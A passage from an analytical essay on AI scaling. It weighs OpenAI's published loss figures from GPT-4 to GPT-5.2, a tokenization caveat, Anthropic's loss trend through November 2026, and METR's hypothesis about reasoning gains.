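The figure of 40 is very rough, because rounding in GPT-4's loss could change it severalfold. But the table shows that OpenAI's progress in pretraining had nearly stopped for two years, which makes any later improvement look like a huge acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 was hardly better on this measure than GPT-4 had been almost three years earlier.

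In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw argues that OpenAI was progressing quickly because it was catching up on a backlog of research. In gw's account, the company struggled for two years to train larger models, solved the problem around March 2026, and then applied two years of accumulated research within about six months. gw doesn't claim to be certain, but treats this as the default explanation unless a better one emerges. If gw is right, the fast pace should end once OpenAI has used up the backlog.

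Some of the earlier standstill could also be a measurement error. Loss is an average per token, and GPT-4o divides text into tokens differently from GPT-4. Suppose the new method needs 5% fewer tokens for the same text. Each token then carries more information and is harder to predict, so a loss of 0.904 per new token equals about 0.86 per old one. If OpenAI did not correct for this, GPT-4o was a clear improvement on GPT-4 that does not show on the graph. Mowshowitz reports that Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts it, but notes that OpenAI's sample of unseen code is small.

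Anthropic's figures, which Kaplan published in December, show a less dramatic change. They measure loss on different text, so only the rates of change are worth comparing. Loss stayed at 0.279 from Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. It then fell to 0.250 by April 2026 and to 0.225 for an unreleased model in November 2026. The last fall was 1.7 times as fast as the average from February 2025 to April 2026. Starting the average in June 2024 instead raises that to 2.7 times, because it adds eight months in which loss did not change.

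Neither Epoch AI's index nor a similar one from METR shows a break in early 2026 to match the one in OpenAI's loss. In a research note that Techkoll describes, METR suggests that models also differ in how well they use long answers to reason before reaching a conclusion. Gains in that skill could raise test scores while loss stays flat, as with o1 and o3. If those gains slowed just as pretraining improved, capability scores could have kept rising at the same pace in 2026. METR presents this as a hypothesis, and testing it would require scores for the same models with and without room to reason.
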